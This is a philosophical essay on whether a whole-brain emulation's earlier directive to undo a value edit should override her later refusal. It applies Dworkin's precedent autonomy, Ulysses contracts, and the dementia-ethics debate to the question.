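# Precedent autonomy and present wishes when a digital mind refuses to have a value edit undone

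## What is in dispute when an edited mind refuses to be changed back?

An advance directive is a competent person's instruction about how others should treat them later, when they may be unable to decide. Doctors encounter these directives mostly in dementia and end-of-life care. Psychiatrists encounter a stricter kind, in which a patient asks to be treated during a future crisis even if they refuse treatment then. A similar problem could arise for a digital mind, which is a mind that runs on a computer, such as an emulated human brain or an AI system. Engineers could make a value edit to such a mind, changing what it cares about directly rather than through persuasion or experience. A mind that accepts an edit for a limited time may want a guarantee that others will undo it. It may therefore sign a reversion directive, an instruction to restore its earlier values even if it objects when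 the time comes, and the dispute begins if it does object.

Philosophers have argued for about forty years over which wish should govern when a patient's earlier instruction conflicts with what the patient wants now. Nobody seems to have published on the digital version. The existing arguments concern human patients and may not apply to a digital mind.

### The case of Ines

Ines is an invented researcher and a whole-brain emulation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, define a whole-brain emulation as a computer-based system that mirrors the causal structure of the brain to a selected level of detail. Ines loves music, plays most evenings, and thinks about it when she should be working. Because she has a demanding year of research ahead, she asks a clinic to reduce her attachment to music for twelve months. She understands the procedure, and nobody pressures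 her. Before the edit she signs a directive: "Restore my former values after twelve months, whatever I then say." At the end of the year, the clinic's staff go through the directive with her. She remembers signing it, understands the explanation, and appears to reason well, but she refuses to have her former values restored.

Here, "the signer" means Ines before the edit, "the edited mind" means Ines after it, and "the restored mind" means Ines after a reversion. These terms leave open whether all three are one person.

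Her refusal could come about in several ways. In version A, the edit did what the clinic promised. Music now gives her mild pleasure and no longing, and the rest of her character is unchanged. She is calm, has filled her evenings with other things, and sees no reason to take back a craving she does not miss. She is not mistaken about any facts, and nothing in her has malfunctioned.

In version B the edit also accidentally removed most of her concern for her sister and two old friends, whom the signer had fully meant to go on caring about. The edited mind remembers these relationships accurately but feels little about them, and she does not want the feeling back. Such an accident is easy to imagine. Bradley and Saad mention that it is difficult to change how a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) operates in only one narrow domain, and there is little reason to expect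 an emulated brain to be easier. The signer agreed to a year without music but never to losing her concern for her sister, so in version B there is a complaint about the edit itself, whatever one thinks of the directive.

In version C, she seems to reason well and can design an experiment or negotiate a contract as well as ever, but the edit damaged her ability to think about the edit itself. She can repeat what the staff tell her about her old love of music but cannot take in that it was hers, so she weighs the choice as if it concerned a stranger.

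Version D starts like version A, with an edit that worked. During the year, however, engineers discover that the reversion procedure has left some other emulations with a lasting dullness of feeling. The edited mind refuses reversion because of this risk, which the signer could not have known about. The risk would have mattered to the signer too, by her own values, and she might have written an exception into the directive. Her words "whatever I then say" literally cover this refusal, but it is far from obvious that she meant them to.

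### What the case leaves out

The case rests on three stipulations, and each removes a question that would otherwise get mixed up with the one about authority.

This discussion assumes that Ines has moral standing, meaning that her interests count for her own sake. That is a large assumption. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, defined "digital mind" to cover any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, including brain simulations, but whether a given emulation has that capacity is an open question. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that an emulation need not be conscious, and that even a conscious one need not be the same person as the human whose brain it copies. If Ines had no experiences and no interests, reverting her would be maintenance on a machine. Whether she is the same person as the human whose brain the engineers copied can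 stay open, because the dispute is between the emulation before the edit and the emulation after it.

Reversion also keeps her memories of the year, so she stands to lose only her present outlook. Bradley and Saad build their argument around an imaginary emulation called Emma, whose makers repeatedly erase her memory and roll her back to earlier, more productive states. If Ines faced the same treatment, she might refuse simply to avoid losing a year of her life, whatever values she wanted to live by.

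Finally, nobody else is in danger whether or not Ines's edit is undone. Emma's makers edit her goals because they fear what an emulation with the wrong goals might do to humanity. A danger like that could justify overriding Ines even if the signer's wish had no authority.

Somebody might still favour undoing the edit for Ines's own good, because they think a life with music in it goes better. That would be a reason to override her refusal even if she had never signed anything, so it cannot explain why the signature matters.

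The law does not settle the question either. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), digital people will by default have no legally protected rights. The paper suggests a possible right to leave certain conditions permanently, along with a ban on reloading saved copies that objected to being reloaded. Such a ban would favor the objector. It is harder to say how it would apply to Ines, who has objected but also asked in advance that her objection be disregarded.

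Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, found the same gap when they had language models play the members of constitutional assemblies and draft constitutions for a community of AI agents. Of the 40 drafts, 35 included rules on consent to modification. Some clauses require an agent's consent before anyone returns it to an earlier state or rewrites its values, while several others make return to an earlier state a right. In Ines's case, the signer could invoke the right to return and the edited mind could invoke the consent rule. Ricaud and Galushko report that no clause in any draft addresses whether consent given before a rollback or rewrite still binds the entity that exists afterwards. They point out that human consent doctrine presupposes that the self who consents survives the act, and that the models borrowed the doctrine without working out how it applies when an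 agent is rolled back or rewritten. This omission suggests that drafters can easily legislate for such edits without noticing the problem, but it is not evidence about the right answer.

### Capacity and advance directives

Medical ethics has a default rule for disagreements of this sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, there is rough consensus that doctors must defer to patients' decisions about their own care if the patients have sufficient mental capacity. The encyclopedia's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the usual parts of this capacity as understanding, appreciation (grasping that the facts apply to oneself), reasoning and communicating a choice. Capacity is specific to each decision, so a patient who cannot settle a complicated medical question may still be able to decide about everyday matters.

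By this test, the edited mind has capacity in versions A and D. She very probably has it in version B too, because caring less about her sister doesn't mean she fails to understand anything. In version C she lacks capacity for this decision, even if she could competently sign a lease the same afternoon.

Some accounts add values as a fifth part of capacity, which matters more for Ines than for most patients. She meets this requirement if she only needs reasonably stable values to decide by. But if she needs the values she held before the edit, then every successfully edited mind lacks capacity by definition, and the decision goes to the signer without any argument for why it should.

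Ordinary advance directives take effect only when the patient has lost capacity. On the orthodox legal view, those deciding for the patient should then honour a substantive directive if there is one. If there isn't, they should work out what the patient would have chosen, and they should turn to the patient's best interests only when they know too little about the patient's earlier values to do that. The authority that a past competent decision keeps over later treatment is called precedent autonomy, and its best-known defender is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In version C the signer's directive can work much as a living will does. In version A it has no such role, because Ines is competent and has chosen, so the clinic has no need to work out what a competent Ines would choose.

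### Ulysses and the Sirens

A directive meant to override a later refusal is often called a Ulysses contract, after the Latin name of Odysseus. In Homer's *Odyssey* (Samuel Butler's 1900 prose translation), Odysseus must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and survive, so he plugs his men's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The Sirens sing that whoever listens will leave wiser. Odysseus longs to hear more and frowns at his men to free him, but two of them tie him tighter while the rest row on. Once the ship is out of earshot, they take out the wax and untie him.

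In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) defines the arrangement as one in which a person gets somebody else to agree to hold her later to her earlier intentions, and to ignore any later attempt of hers to withdraw the authorisation. Ines's arrangement with the clinic fits this description completely. Franklin-Hall then asks why the person's will at the later time should lack the authority it had at the earlier one, and Ines asks the clinic the same question. Bradley and Saad raise a related worry about Emma, whose psychology changes so drastically that her consent at one point does not guarantee her consent at another. Ines's wishes are known at both points, since she consented before the edit and refuses now.

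However, the story makes the signer's case look stronger than it is. The sailors only restrain Odysseus until the song stops, whereas the clinic would have to edit Ines's mind a second time, over her protest. Odysseus is under the spell for the length of a song, while Ines has had a year to build a life around her new priorities. Because the crew have wax in their ears and cannot hear the Sirens, they also cannot judge whether Odysseus has learned anything that should change the plan, and they have no reason to suspect that he has. In version D the edited mind has learned such a thing, and staff who ignored everything she said would miss it. Writers on psychiatric care have noticed a similar mismatch. *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), a doctoral dissertation that defends such agreements, begins from Homer's text and finds that the modern versions differ from it in ways that need further justification.

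### Two human comparisons

Philosophers have most often discussed the comparison with dementia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and finds the prospect of life with Alzheimer's disease degrading. She may put in writing that she does not want doctors to prolong her life in that state. Once she is ill, she no longer holds this conviction. She likes gardening and listening to music, perhaps she is still attached to people around her, and her present interests seem to favour staying alive. As with Ines, her earlier values conflict with later ones that have no place for the old concern. Unlike Ines in version A, the woman has also lost much of her ability to decide.

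The other comparison is recurrent psychiatric crisis. Matthé Scholten, an ethicist at Ruhr-Universität Bochum, explains that compulsory admission requires a risk of significant harm to health. He says people with bipolar disorder have often done themselves social and financial damage well before that point, for instance by spending heavily while manic. A self-binding directive, which Dutch law recognises, lets them ask in advance for involuntary admission once a partner or friend sees behaviour the directive describes.

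One psychiatric case is particularly close to Ines's. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) describes J.S., a 24-year-old man with schizophrenia who in 1982 was taking a drug that relieved his psychosis but caused uncontrollable movements of his legs, arms and tongue. He signed consent forms for an experimental programme that might reduce these movements. The programme began by stopping all his medication. Without it he became psychotic again, and he refused the experimental drug. Like the signer, J.S. had agreed to the step that produced his refusal. Unlike the clinic in version A, though, his doctors had a reason to doubt the refusal, because he was psychotic.

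| Case | What caused the change | Does capacity remain? | Is the change reversible? | Does the earlier outlook return by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | An edit she chose | Yes in A, B and D; not for this decision in C | Yes, by reversion | No |
| Dementia | A disease nobody chose | For simpler decisions at first, then less and less | No | No |
| Recurrent psychiatric crisis | An episode of illness, such as mania or psychosis | Often impaired, sometimes intact | Usually, with treatment or time | Usually, when the episode ends |

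On capacity, version A is closer to psychiatric cases than to advanced dementia. According to *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003), critics called Ulysses contracts paternalistic from the start because they override a legally competent patient's present request in favour of a past one.

Ines differs from both groups in whether her earlier outlook will return. A psychiatric patient usually recovers the old point of view and can then judge what others did in the meantime. A person with advanced dementia never recovers it. Ines recovers it only if the clinic carries out the reversion she is refusing, so the clinic's decision also determines which outlook she will judge that decision from. Waiting can be sensible with a psychotic patient, because the illness may lift and the patient can then decide. With Ines, waiting does not avoid the choice, because for as long as the clinic waits, it is following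 the edited mind's wishes over the signer's.

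## Why would the earlier decision bind? Dworkin's argument

To restore Ines's old values, the clinic would need a reason to rank a decision signed a year ago above her present refusal. Ronald Dworkin made the best-known argument that an earlier decision can have this kind of authority. He wrote about people with dementia, first in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) and then in the last chapter of *Life's Dominion* (1993). His argument rests on an account of what the right to make one's own decisions is for, which can also be applied to an edited mind. In a single clause, he adds a condition that matters a great deal in Ines's case.

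### Margo and her imagined directive

Margo was a real patient whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student and described in a short piece, *Margo's Logo* (1991). Dale recounts in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* that she had developed Alzheimer's disease fairly young and had almost no physical complaints. She leafed through mystery novels and painted the same picture every day in art class. Firlik found her carefree and always cheerful, and he wondered whether the disease was part of the reason. Dale notes that Firlik leaves out the early stages of her illness, which in many patients bring confusion and fear.

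In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo, years earlier and fully competent, had signed instructions about her care in case she developed Alzheimer's. *The Importance of Being Important* (1995), an article about the book, describes a milder form of these instructions, in which Margo refuses treatment for any life-threatening illness, and a harsher one, in which she asks others to kill her quickly and painlessly once the disease has definitely set in. Dale tells the story as if the real Margo had signed a directive, but Dworkin invented it as a thought experiment. In Dworkin's version, Margo also has no close relatives on hand, so the doctors have only her two sets of wishes to consider, much as the clinic does with Ines.

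Dworkin thinks we can see a patient like Margo both as a person with dementia, with the needs and pleasures she has today, and as a person who has become demented, whose illness is one stage of a longer life. His argument takes the second view, which requires the competent woman and the ill woman to be the same person. Otherwise, the directive would be one person's attempt to control another. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and he concedes that if he is wrong, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions. Whether identity survives a value edit is a separate question, and for now it is simplest to assume that Ines is one person throughout.

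### What the right to decide protects

Competent adults may smoke and make poor investments. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life, and a patient may choose to die rather than lose both legs. Dworkin asks why others should respect such choices if they think the choices are bad for the person making them.

One common view, which Dworkin calls the evidentiary view of autonomy, is that we should respect people's choices because they usually know their own interests better than others do. On this view, doctors and officials who think they know better are mostly wrong, so everyone does better in the long run under a general rule of non-interference. This gives no support to the choices of someone with severe dementia, who is unlikely to know her own interests better than her doctors do. An old living will gets little support either, because people are poor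 judges of what would be good for them in circumstances they have never faced and with desires they do not yet have.

If the evidentiary view were right, it would probably favour Ines's refusal. The signer had never lived a week without her love of music, whereas the edited mind remembers living both with it and without it. Someone defending the signer could answer that remembering a passion is a poor guide to its worth once the feeling has gone. That is a fair point, but it reduces the edited mind's advantage without removing it.

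Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because the right to decide also covers choices that do not aim at the chooser's good. Many smokers agree that smoking is bad for them and wish they didn't do it. A patient may turn down treatment he knows he needs because other people need it more. Others have to let both of them choose, and the reason can't be that they are good judges of their own welfare, since each admits that he is acting against it.

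Dworkin instead defends the integrity view, on which autonomy makes each person responsible for shaping a life around a coherent sense of character and conviction, so that we can "lead our own lives rather than being led along them". A single decision matters because of its place in that project. Dworkin does not expect anyone to be fully consistent, and he mentions people who are fanatical about their health but still smoke. The right to autonomy protects the capacity to shape a life this way, whether people use it well or waste most of it. Being able to make someone's life more coherent therefore does not give an outsider authority over it.

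The capacity Dworkin has in mind is a general ability to see particular decisions in the context of a whole life. It is broader than decision-making capacity, which doctors assess one choice at a time. *Life's Dominion* keeps this broad test and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the capacity as the ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". Earlier decisions take precedence only after a much more general loss than the inability to make one complicated medical decision.

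Dworkin holds that a mildly demented person still has the capacity for autonomy if her choices are reasonably stable, fit reasonably well with her earlier life and are no more inconsistent than other people's. She has lost it if her demands systematically contradict each other or show no coherent character. He adds, with a "perhaps", that she may also have lost it if her choices are radically discontinuous with the values of her previous life. This could matter for a mind whose values have been edited.

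A person with serious dementia has no present autonomy for others to respect. Her caregivers must still act in her interests, which depend partly on her likes and dislikes, but she no longer has the right to decide against those interests. She had that right when she wrote her directive, and she was then making the kind of judgement the integrity view protects, about the shape of the life she wanted to have led. Part of controlling a whole life is deciding in advance what will happen when one can no longer decide, which Dworkin calls precedent autonomy. Margo last exercised her capacity for autonomy on this subject in her directive. Her present contentment is real, but it is not another decision of that kind, so the directive governs.

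Dworkin calls the consequences austere. Respect for autonomy would require doctors to deny life-prolonging care to a patient who pleads for it, because of a document she signed years before. He allows that they may be unable to do this, and may have good reasons not to, but he thinks treating her would still violate her autonomy.

Dworkin also limits the doctrine to decisions the patient actually made with her present circumstances in mind. In an American case he cites, a family persuaded a judge to end a patient's treatment by arguing that such a vigorous man would not have wanted to go on. For Dworkin, such a guess can help to show what is in the patient's interests, but it is not an exercise of the patient's autonomy. He thinks the point of autonomy is to let people make their own lives, so others may not make a life for someone because they find it more in character.

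### The Jehovah's Witness who asks for blood

Dworkin uses a series of examples about a Jehovah's Witness to answer the possible objection that autonomy concerns only present decisions, so a past decision is only evidence of what the person wants now. These examples are the closest he comes to Ines's situation.

The Witness signs a formal document saying he must not receive a transfusion even if, out of weakness of will, he asks for one to save his life. Dworkin says that the Witness, like Ulysses, wants others to tie him "to the mast of his faith". When the emergency comes, the Witness begs for blood. Dworkin thinks respect for his autonomy does not require anyone to ignore the plea.

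There are two possible reasons for giving him the blood, and only the first supports the objection. The first is that he wants it now, and only present wants matter. The second is that by asking for it he has made a new decision, which he is still entitled to make. To separate them, Dworkin supposes that the accident that made the transfusion necessary also deranged the man, and that he demands the blood in that state. If only present wants matter, he should get it, but if what matters is his standing to decide, his earlier refusal still holds because he is in no condition to replace it. Dworkin adds that the doctors are confident the man would recover his senses and be appalled, because he considered the transfusion much worse than dying. Dworkin believes that giving the blood would then violate the man's autonomy, and he concludes that a past decision can bind a person who now wants something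 else.

Dworkin also tests whether the expected regret, rather than the derangement, explains this verdict. He imagines the Witness fully competent and begging for a transfusion simply because he finds that he wants to live, while everyone is sure he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin thinks he should have it, even though the regret is as certain as before. He concludes that in the derangement case the predicted regret matters only because it confirms that the man had not changed his mind while he was able to.

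These examples explain the condition Dworkin puts on precedent autonomy. A person's past decisions about treatment during dementia bind, even against his present desires, provided he "did not change his mind while he was still in charge of his ...". Dworkin adds in a footnote that someone who gives in to a great temptation and abandons his settled convictions may still be exercising autonomy. He thinks it a serious mistake to treat such a person like someone who has lost the capacity for autonomy altogether.

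### The separate argument from Margo's good

So far Dworkin has argued only from Margo's right to decide. He also thinks following the directive would be good for her, and this second argument could hold even if the first failed.

Dworkin's argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, gives the example of a casual golfer, and quotes Dworkin's remark that people who don't share his pleasures "are not making a mistake". Critical interests concern what makes a life good as a whole. A person can be wrong about these, and is worse off if they go unmet. Dale's examples are parents who give up sleep to raise their children and athletes who put up with pain for a better chance of winning. Dworkin generally ranks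 critical interests above experiential ones.

Margo's days are pleasant, so her experiential interests favour treatment. On Dworkin's view, her critical interests are those she formed while she could still judge her life as a whole, and by that judgement a long final period of dementia makes the whole life worse. His 1986 article gives the similar example of a patient who wants care that would make him a serious burden to his family. Dworkin asks whether the care is really in the man's overall interest, however much he now wants it, if people lead better lives when they are not such a burden.

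This argument depends on two further claims. The first is that a person can have a critical interest without feeling it at the time. *The Importance of Being Important* notes that Dworkin even allows events before a person's birth to be in or against her interests. If so, Margo's forgetting what she cared about does not show that it has stopped mattering to how her life goes. The second claim is that she can't form new critical interests to replace the old ones. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, quotes Dworkin's description of what is missing, a sense of "a whole life, a past joined to a future". Somebody without that sense can enjoy an afternoon but cannot have a view about whether her life is going well. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes this second claim for many patients with dementia, but it does not apply to Ines, who plainly has a sense of her whole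 life.

### Who is in charge of Ines's life?

In version A, the edited mind has held steady priorities for a year, and the rest of her character is unchanged. She understands the directive, remembers why she signed it and can explain how refusing fits the life she now means to lead. By Dworkin's tests she is in charge of her own life, and she has changed her mind. The condition on precedent autonomy is therefore not met, and the directive loses the authority it would have had if she had become incapable. Dworkin's theory, which people usually cite in favour of earlier wishes, seems to support her refusal.

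The wording of the directive does not change this result. The signer wrote "whatever I then say" to guard against such a refusal, but the Witness's document contained the same kind of clause, and Dworkin still thinks he should have his transfusion. The edited mind's position is in one respect stronger, because she is calm and is acting on values she has held for months, while the Witness abandons his convictions under pressure and everyone expects him to regret it.

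Dworkin states what he believes people should do in the Witness example without deriving it from a deeper principle. Refusing the plea would also kill the man, so some readers may agree with Dworkin out of mercy, without having settled whether a competent person can bind his later competent self. Ines's life is not at risk, so they may learn little about her case from the example. Still, the integrity view provides a reason for Dworkin's answer that does not depend on the stakes. If autonomy means that a person runs her own life, then someone who overrides her while she is able to run it takes that role from her, whether the decision concerns a blood transfusion or music. A defender of the directive would have to argue that the power to run one's life includes the power to give some of it up in advance, which Dworkin's treatment of the Witness suggests he would reject.

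Version C looks like an easier case for reversion. The edited mind cannot understand that the old love of music was hers, so her refusal does not count as a competent change of mind. The signer's instruction is therefore the last competent decision, and precedent autonomy gives the clinic its strongest ground for acting in this version.

Even so, version C does not fit Dworkin's account neatly. He requires a general loss of the ability to run one's life, and this mind still manages her other affairs. If the damage leaves her unable to connect any of her past convictions with herself, she can no longer see her decisions in the context of a whole life, and she has lost what Dworkin thinks the right protects. If her blind spot covers only the edit, she may still count as competent overall under his test. The clinic could then appeal to the ordinary medical rule that a directive on a particular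 decision takes effect when the patient lacks capacity for that decision. Treating her as incompetent on this one subject would be a modest extension of Dworkin's view.

Dworkin also requires an actual decision, which further limits when a directive binds. Suppose the edited mind had the damage of version C and engineers had also discovered the risk of dulled feeling from version D, which the signer had not considered when she signed. Her incapacity would remove one obstacle to following the directive, but the clinic would still have to show that she had decided about circumstances like these.

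### Do the signer's critical interests survive the edit?

The best reply on the signer's behalf uses the argument from beneficence. She was expressing a view of her whole life, in which music was central and the year without it was an interruption, rather than just reporting what she enjoyed that week. Critical interests of this sort persist even when the feeling behind them is gone. The edit removed the longing, but on this reply a life that never returns to music is still worse for Ines, and the edited mind is no better able than Margo to see this.

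This reply works only if Ines's love of music was a critical interest. If it was a taste, like the golfer's, then the edited mind makes no mistake by not sharing it, and her life is no worse for the change. The signer was willing to go without music for a year for her research, but that doesn't settle the question, since people also put off things that are central to their lives. The reply is stronger in version B, because concern for a sister is more plausibly a critical interest than a fondness for playing in the evenings, and the signer never agreed to give up that concern.

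Suppose, then, that music was a critical interest. Hershenov (2016) doubts that such interests can outlast the capacities that produced them, and argues that the interests Dworkin attributes to Margo do not survive the disease's destruction of her brain. This objection has less force against the signer, because Ines has had no such destruction. She remembers her old view, can explain it, and could probably write a good defence of it, but she has lost the attachment. Dworkin does not think an interest requires a current attachment. One may reasonably disagree, but the reply can be tested on his terms.

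On Dworkin's terms, the difficulty is that Ines still has a view of her whole life after the edit. She can look back over the years of playing and conclude that they were good, and that the rest of her life will be better with her evenings free for other things. Margo has no later judgement of that kind to set against the one in her directive. Ines has two views, and we can't choose between them on the ground that critical interests concern the whole life, because both views do.

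The signer's view is the older one and shaped more of the life. But people often give up old commitments for new ones, and *The Importance of Being Important* suggests that Dworkin would presumably agree that someone may abandon a long-standing ambition without offending against the value of her own life. A woman who leaves the church at sixty does not have to return because her faith lasted longer than her doubt has. The signer's case is no stronger for having foreseen the disagreement and ruled on it in advance, since the Witness had done the same.

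The origins of the two views look like a more promising difference. The signer's love of music grew over years of playing, while the edited mind's indifference came from a procedure. *The Importance of Being Important* quotes a line from *Life's Dominion* in which Dworkin writes that "value cannot be poured into a life from the outside" and that the person whose life it is must generate it. The signer's defenders could say that the engineers poured in the new outlook. The edited mind could answer that Ines ordered the procedure herself, and that the clinic would be pouring in value if it now restored a passion she doesn't want. Dworkin's line alone doesn't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on whether the edited values are her own. That question is about the edit and would arise even if nobody had signed a directive.

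The reply has another problem, even if the signer was right about everything. Suppose Ines's life would go better with music back in it. The edited mind is then refusing something that is good for her. Competent people often do this, and Dworkin rejected the evidentiary view because it could not explain why others must let them. He says that a patient with severe dementia has lost the right "as competent people do, himself to decide contrary to those interests", but the edited mind in version A has not lost that right. Her surviving critical interests might give the clinic good reason to argue with her and ask her to reconsider, but on Dworkin's account they do not permit the clinic to edit her.

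The signer's defenders therefore need to show that the edited mind lacks the capacity to decide. They could cite Dworkin's suggestion that choices radically discontinuous with a person's earlier values may be a sign of lost capacity. This gives them little support in version A, where one attachment has weakened and nothing else has changed. The change in version B is larger, but a person who has grown cold towards three people can still run her life. Dworkin was also writing about patients whose illness had damaged their reasoning, in whom a sudden break with old values is a likely symptom of the damage. A competent adult who converts to a religion or leaves one can break with her past just as sharply, and nobody thinks she loses the right to decide.

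In another footnote, Dworkin considers a patient who is lucid only from time to time and wants different things in each lucid period. He says such a patient does not have the capacity for autonomy "periodically", because it is a capacity to give structure to a continuing life. One could argue that a mind whose values change on a schedule has no such structure, and so lacks the capacity too. But that patient lapses into more serious dementia between his lucid periods, and Ines has reasoned well all year. If the planned change did show that she lacked the capacity, that would count against the signer, who arranged the change, as well as against the edited mind.

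A more drastic edit would fit Dworkin's suggestion better. Suppose the clinic had replaced nearly everything Ines cared about, so that hardly any of her choices made sense in terms of her earlier life. The case that she had lost charge of her life would then be strongest. But many philosophers think a person survives only as long as enough of her psychology continues, and they would also doubt whether the mind refusing reversion after such an edit is Ines. Dworkin does not share their theory of identity, but he accepts that his argument fails if the person who signed the directive and the later patient are different people. For anyone who holds that theory, a bigger edit makes it easier to argue that the refusal lacks authority, but it also makes it harder to explain why the signer should have any authority over the mind that is refusing.

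## Why would present wishes prevail? The replies of Dresser and Jaworska

Dworkin's theory protects Ines's refusal in version A because she still runs her own life. Two of his critics, the law professor Rebecca Dresser, in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), and the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, defend the present wishes of patients with dementia who can no longer run theirs. Both think Dworkin gives too much power to a directive like Margo's. Jaworska's argument for following Margo's present wishes supports Ines's refusal even more strongly, because Ines has the abilities that Margo has lost. Dresser makes several separate points, and some of them rely on facts about dementia that don't apply to a value edit.

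### What is good for the patient now

Dresser argues that when patients with dementia can still enjoy and take part in their lives, others should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten their deaths. Her reasoning goes back to her 1986 article *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, where she wrote that such patients' interests are "invariably a function of their physical and mental capacities". Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, calls this the Presentist Model, on which a person has an interest in something only if she can still care about it. Dresser accepts that dignity and privacy matter to competent people, but she thinks it is nonsense to say they affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments.

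Franklin-Hall imagines a Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives fairly happily in a care home, where he has friends and enjoys the group activities. He also walks around the common areas half undressed, and the staff give him hardly any privacy because he doesn't seem to mind. His children remember that he used to think a dignified life required propriety and privacy. If he can no longer care about either, the Presentist Model implies that the staff are not harming him.

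Dresser also argued in 1986 that anyone who decides for a patient can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that the patient's earlier interests went unfulfilled, but nobody can go back and fulfil them. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jaworska suggests that Dworkin would likely answer that people can still satisfy some past interests. It would be pointless to give a grown woman the dolls she once wanted if she would no longer enjoy them, but a sailor's friends can preserve his wooden boat for his sake even after he has died. For Dworkin, Margo's critical interests are like the sailor's interest in his boat.

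For Margo this disagreement decides the outcome, because her present welfare favours treatment and her earlier judgement favours death. It decides much less for Ines in version A. Suppose the clinic's staff put the directive aside and ask only what would be best for her from now on. If they leave her alone, she will have calm evenings and a satisfying life. If they revert her, she will have her music back, along with the longing it brings, and her life with both was good too. The restored mind's years lie in the future as much as the edited mind's, so looking only at the future favours neither.

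Asking what Ines wants does not break the tie, because the edited mind wants to stay as she is and the restored mind would want her music. One could reasonably hold that only her present wants count, but that view gives authority directly to her present wish, and the argument no longer depends on her welfare.

The Presentist Model has a similar problem. A patient with advanced dementia will never again be capable of caring about her old ideals, but Ines would care about music again as soon as the clinic restored her values. Whether she is "still capable" of caring about it depends on whether one counts a capacity she would get from the procedure she is refusing.

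In the other versions, it is clearer what would be good for her. If reversion might permanently dull her feelings, as in version D, that is a strong reason to leave her alone. In version B, many people would say that Ines is worse off without her closest relationships, however little she minds. If they are right, concern for her present good favours the signer. A distressing, forced procedure is bad for her in any version, though perhaps only briefly. So an appeal to present welfare does not protect the edited mind's refusal in every case.

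Some critics of Dworkin instead give weight to the refusal itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seana Shiffrin sees the ability to control one's experiences through one's own choices as a key point of autonomy. On her view, anyone who can still do this has a claim on others, even if her choices express no settled character. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly defends a right to present autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it provides. Dworkin's supporters can reply that acting on one's values is much more important than just exercising one's will, so the competent signer's wishes still outrank those of a patient who can only say yes or no. This reply does not help the signer against the edited mind, who exercises her will and acts on her values when she refuses.

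### What the signer could foresee

Dresser also doubts that people know enough when they sign a directive. In a lecture at the University of Virginia School of Law, she said that directives are often brief and that the people who write them may not envision how they would experience life with dementia. She asked whether people can imagine what they would want in a future when they "won't have the same concerns that they have now".

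The signer was in much the same position, since she was writing for a mind that would not share her concern for music. Psychologists have tested how well people foresee changes in themselves, and the best-known work is *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). In one study, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated how important ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. They were then randomly assigned either to give the ratings they would have given ten years earlier or to predict the ratings they would give in ten years. The researchers could then compare, for example, the changes thirty-year-olds expected over the next decade with the changes forty-year-olds remembered from the same ages. People looking ahead expected less change than people ten years older reported. The gap was larger among the young, but it also appeared among those over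 fifty.

Quoidbach and colleagues thought that this mistake leads to bad decisions, and they tested the idea on 170 people. Some said how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and the average was $129. Others said how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago within the next week, and the average was $80.

People may remember more change than really happened, in which case the predictions could be right and the memories wrong. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the finding would be easier to believe with data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly addressed this by comparing their results with an American survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They used a statistic on which a higher number means less change. It was 0.52 between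 the survey's two measurements, 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. The memories therefore matched the real amount of change much better than the predictions did. However, this check covered personality, not values, and it compared different people who had taken different tests.

Another objection concerns a study in which people said whether their favourite food, music, hobby and so on would be the same in ten years. The science writer Berreby reports the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's point that someone who fully expects to change can still correctly answer "the same" to every item, because no single change is likely. This is a good criticism of the study about preferences, but it has less force against a follow-up in which 1,163 people instead estimated how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change.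 They too expected less change than older people reported.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, ran a better test by following the same people over time. They surveyed 155 college students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. In the first survey, the students rated their personality and values and predicted their later ratings. In the second, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their earlier answers. On average, they changed considerably more than they had predicted. They also remembered less change than had taken place, so exaggerated memories cannot explain this result.

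Some of the measured change may be noise, because people rarely answer a questionnaire exactly the same way twice. Only one measure, a ten-item personality test, did not show the general pattern, and it was the more reliable of the two personality tests the researchers used. The participants were also young, and the studies covered short periods. The safest reading is that people underestimate how much they will change, but these studies do not establish by how much.

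Molouki and colleagues also looked at the direction of change, counting higher ratings on most traits and values as improvements. The students mainly failed to foresee that they would get worse. In the first group, those whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale but dropped by about 12.

This evidence applies less well to Ines, because none of these participants had arranged to have their values altered. She expected to care less about music, since she paid a clinic to make that happen, and her words "whatever I then say" show that she also foresaw a refusal. But she had never lived with the new outlook, so she could not know how good a life she would build around it. She also didn't know what else the edit would change, which is what goes wrong in version B.

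The students' optimism may even be a reason to sign directives. Someone who underestimates the chance of changing for the worse will probably be too slow to ask for a guarantee that others will change her back. If people make this error about edits, more of them have reason to sign reversion directives, and the error does not discredit those who already have.

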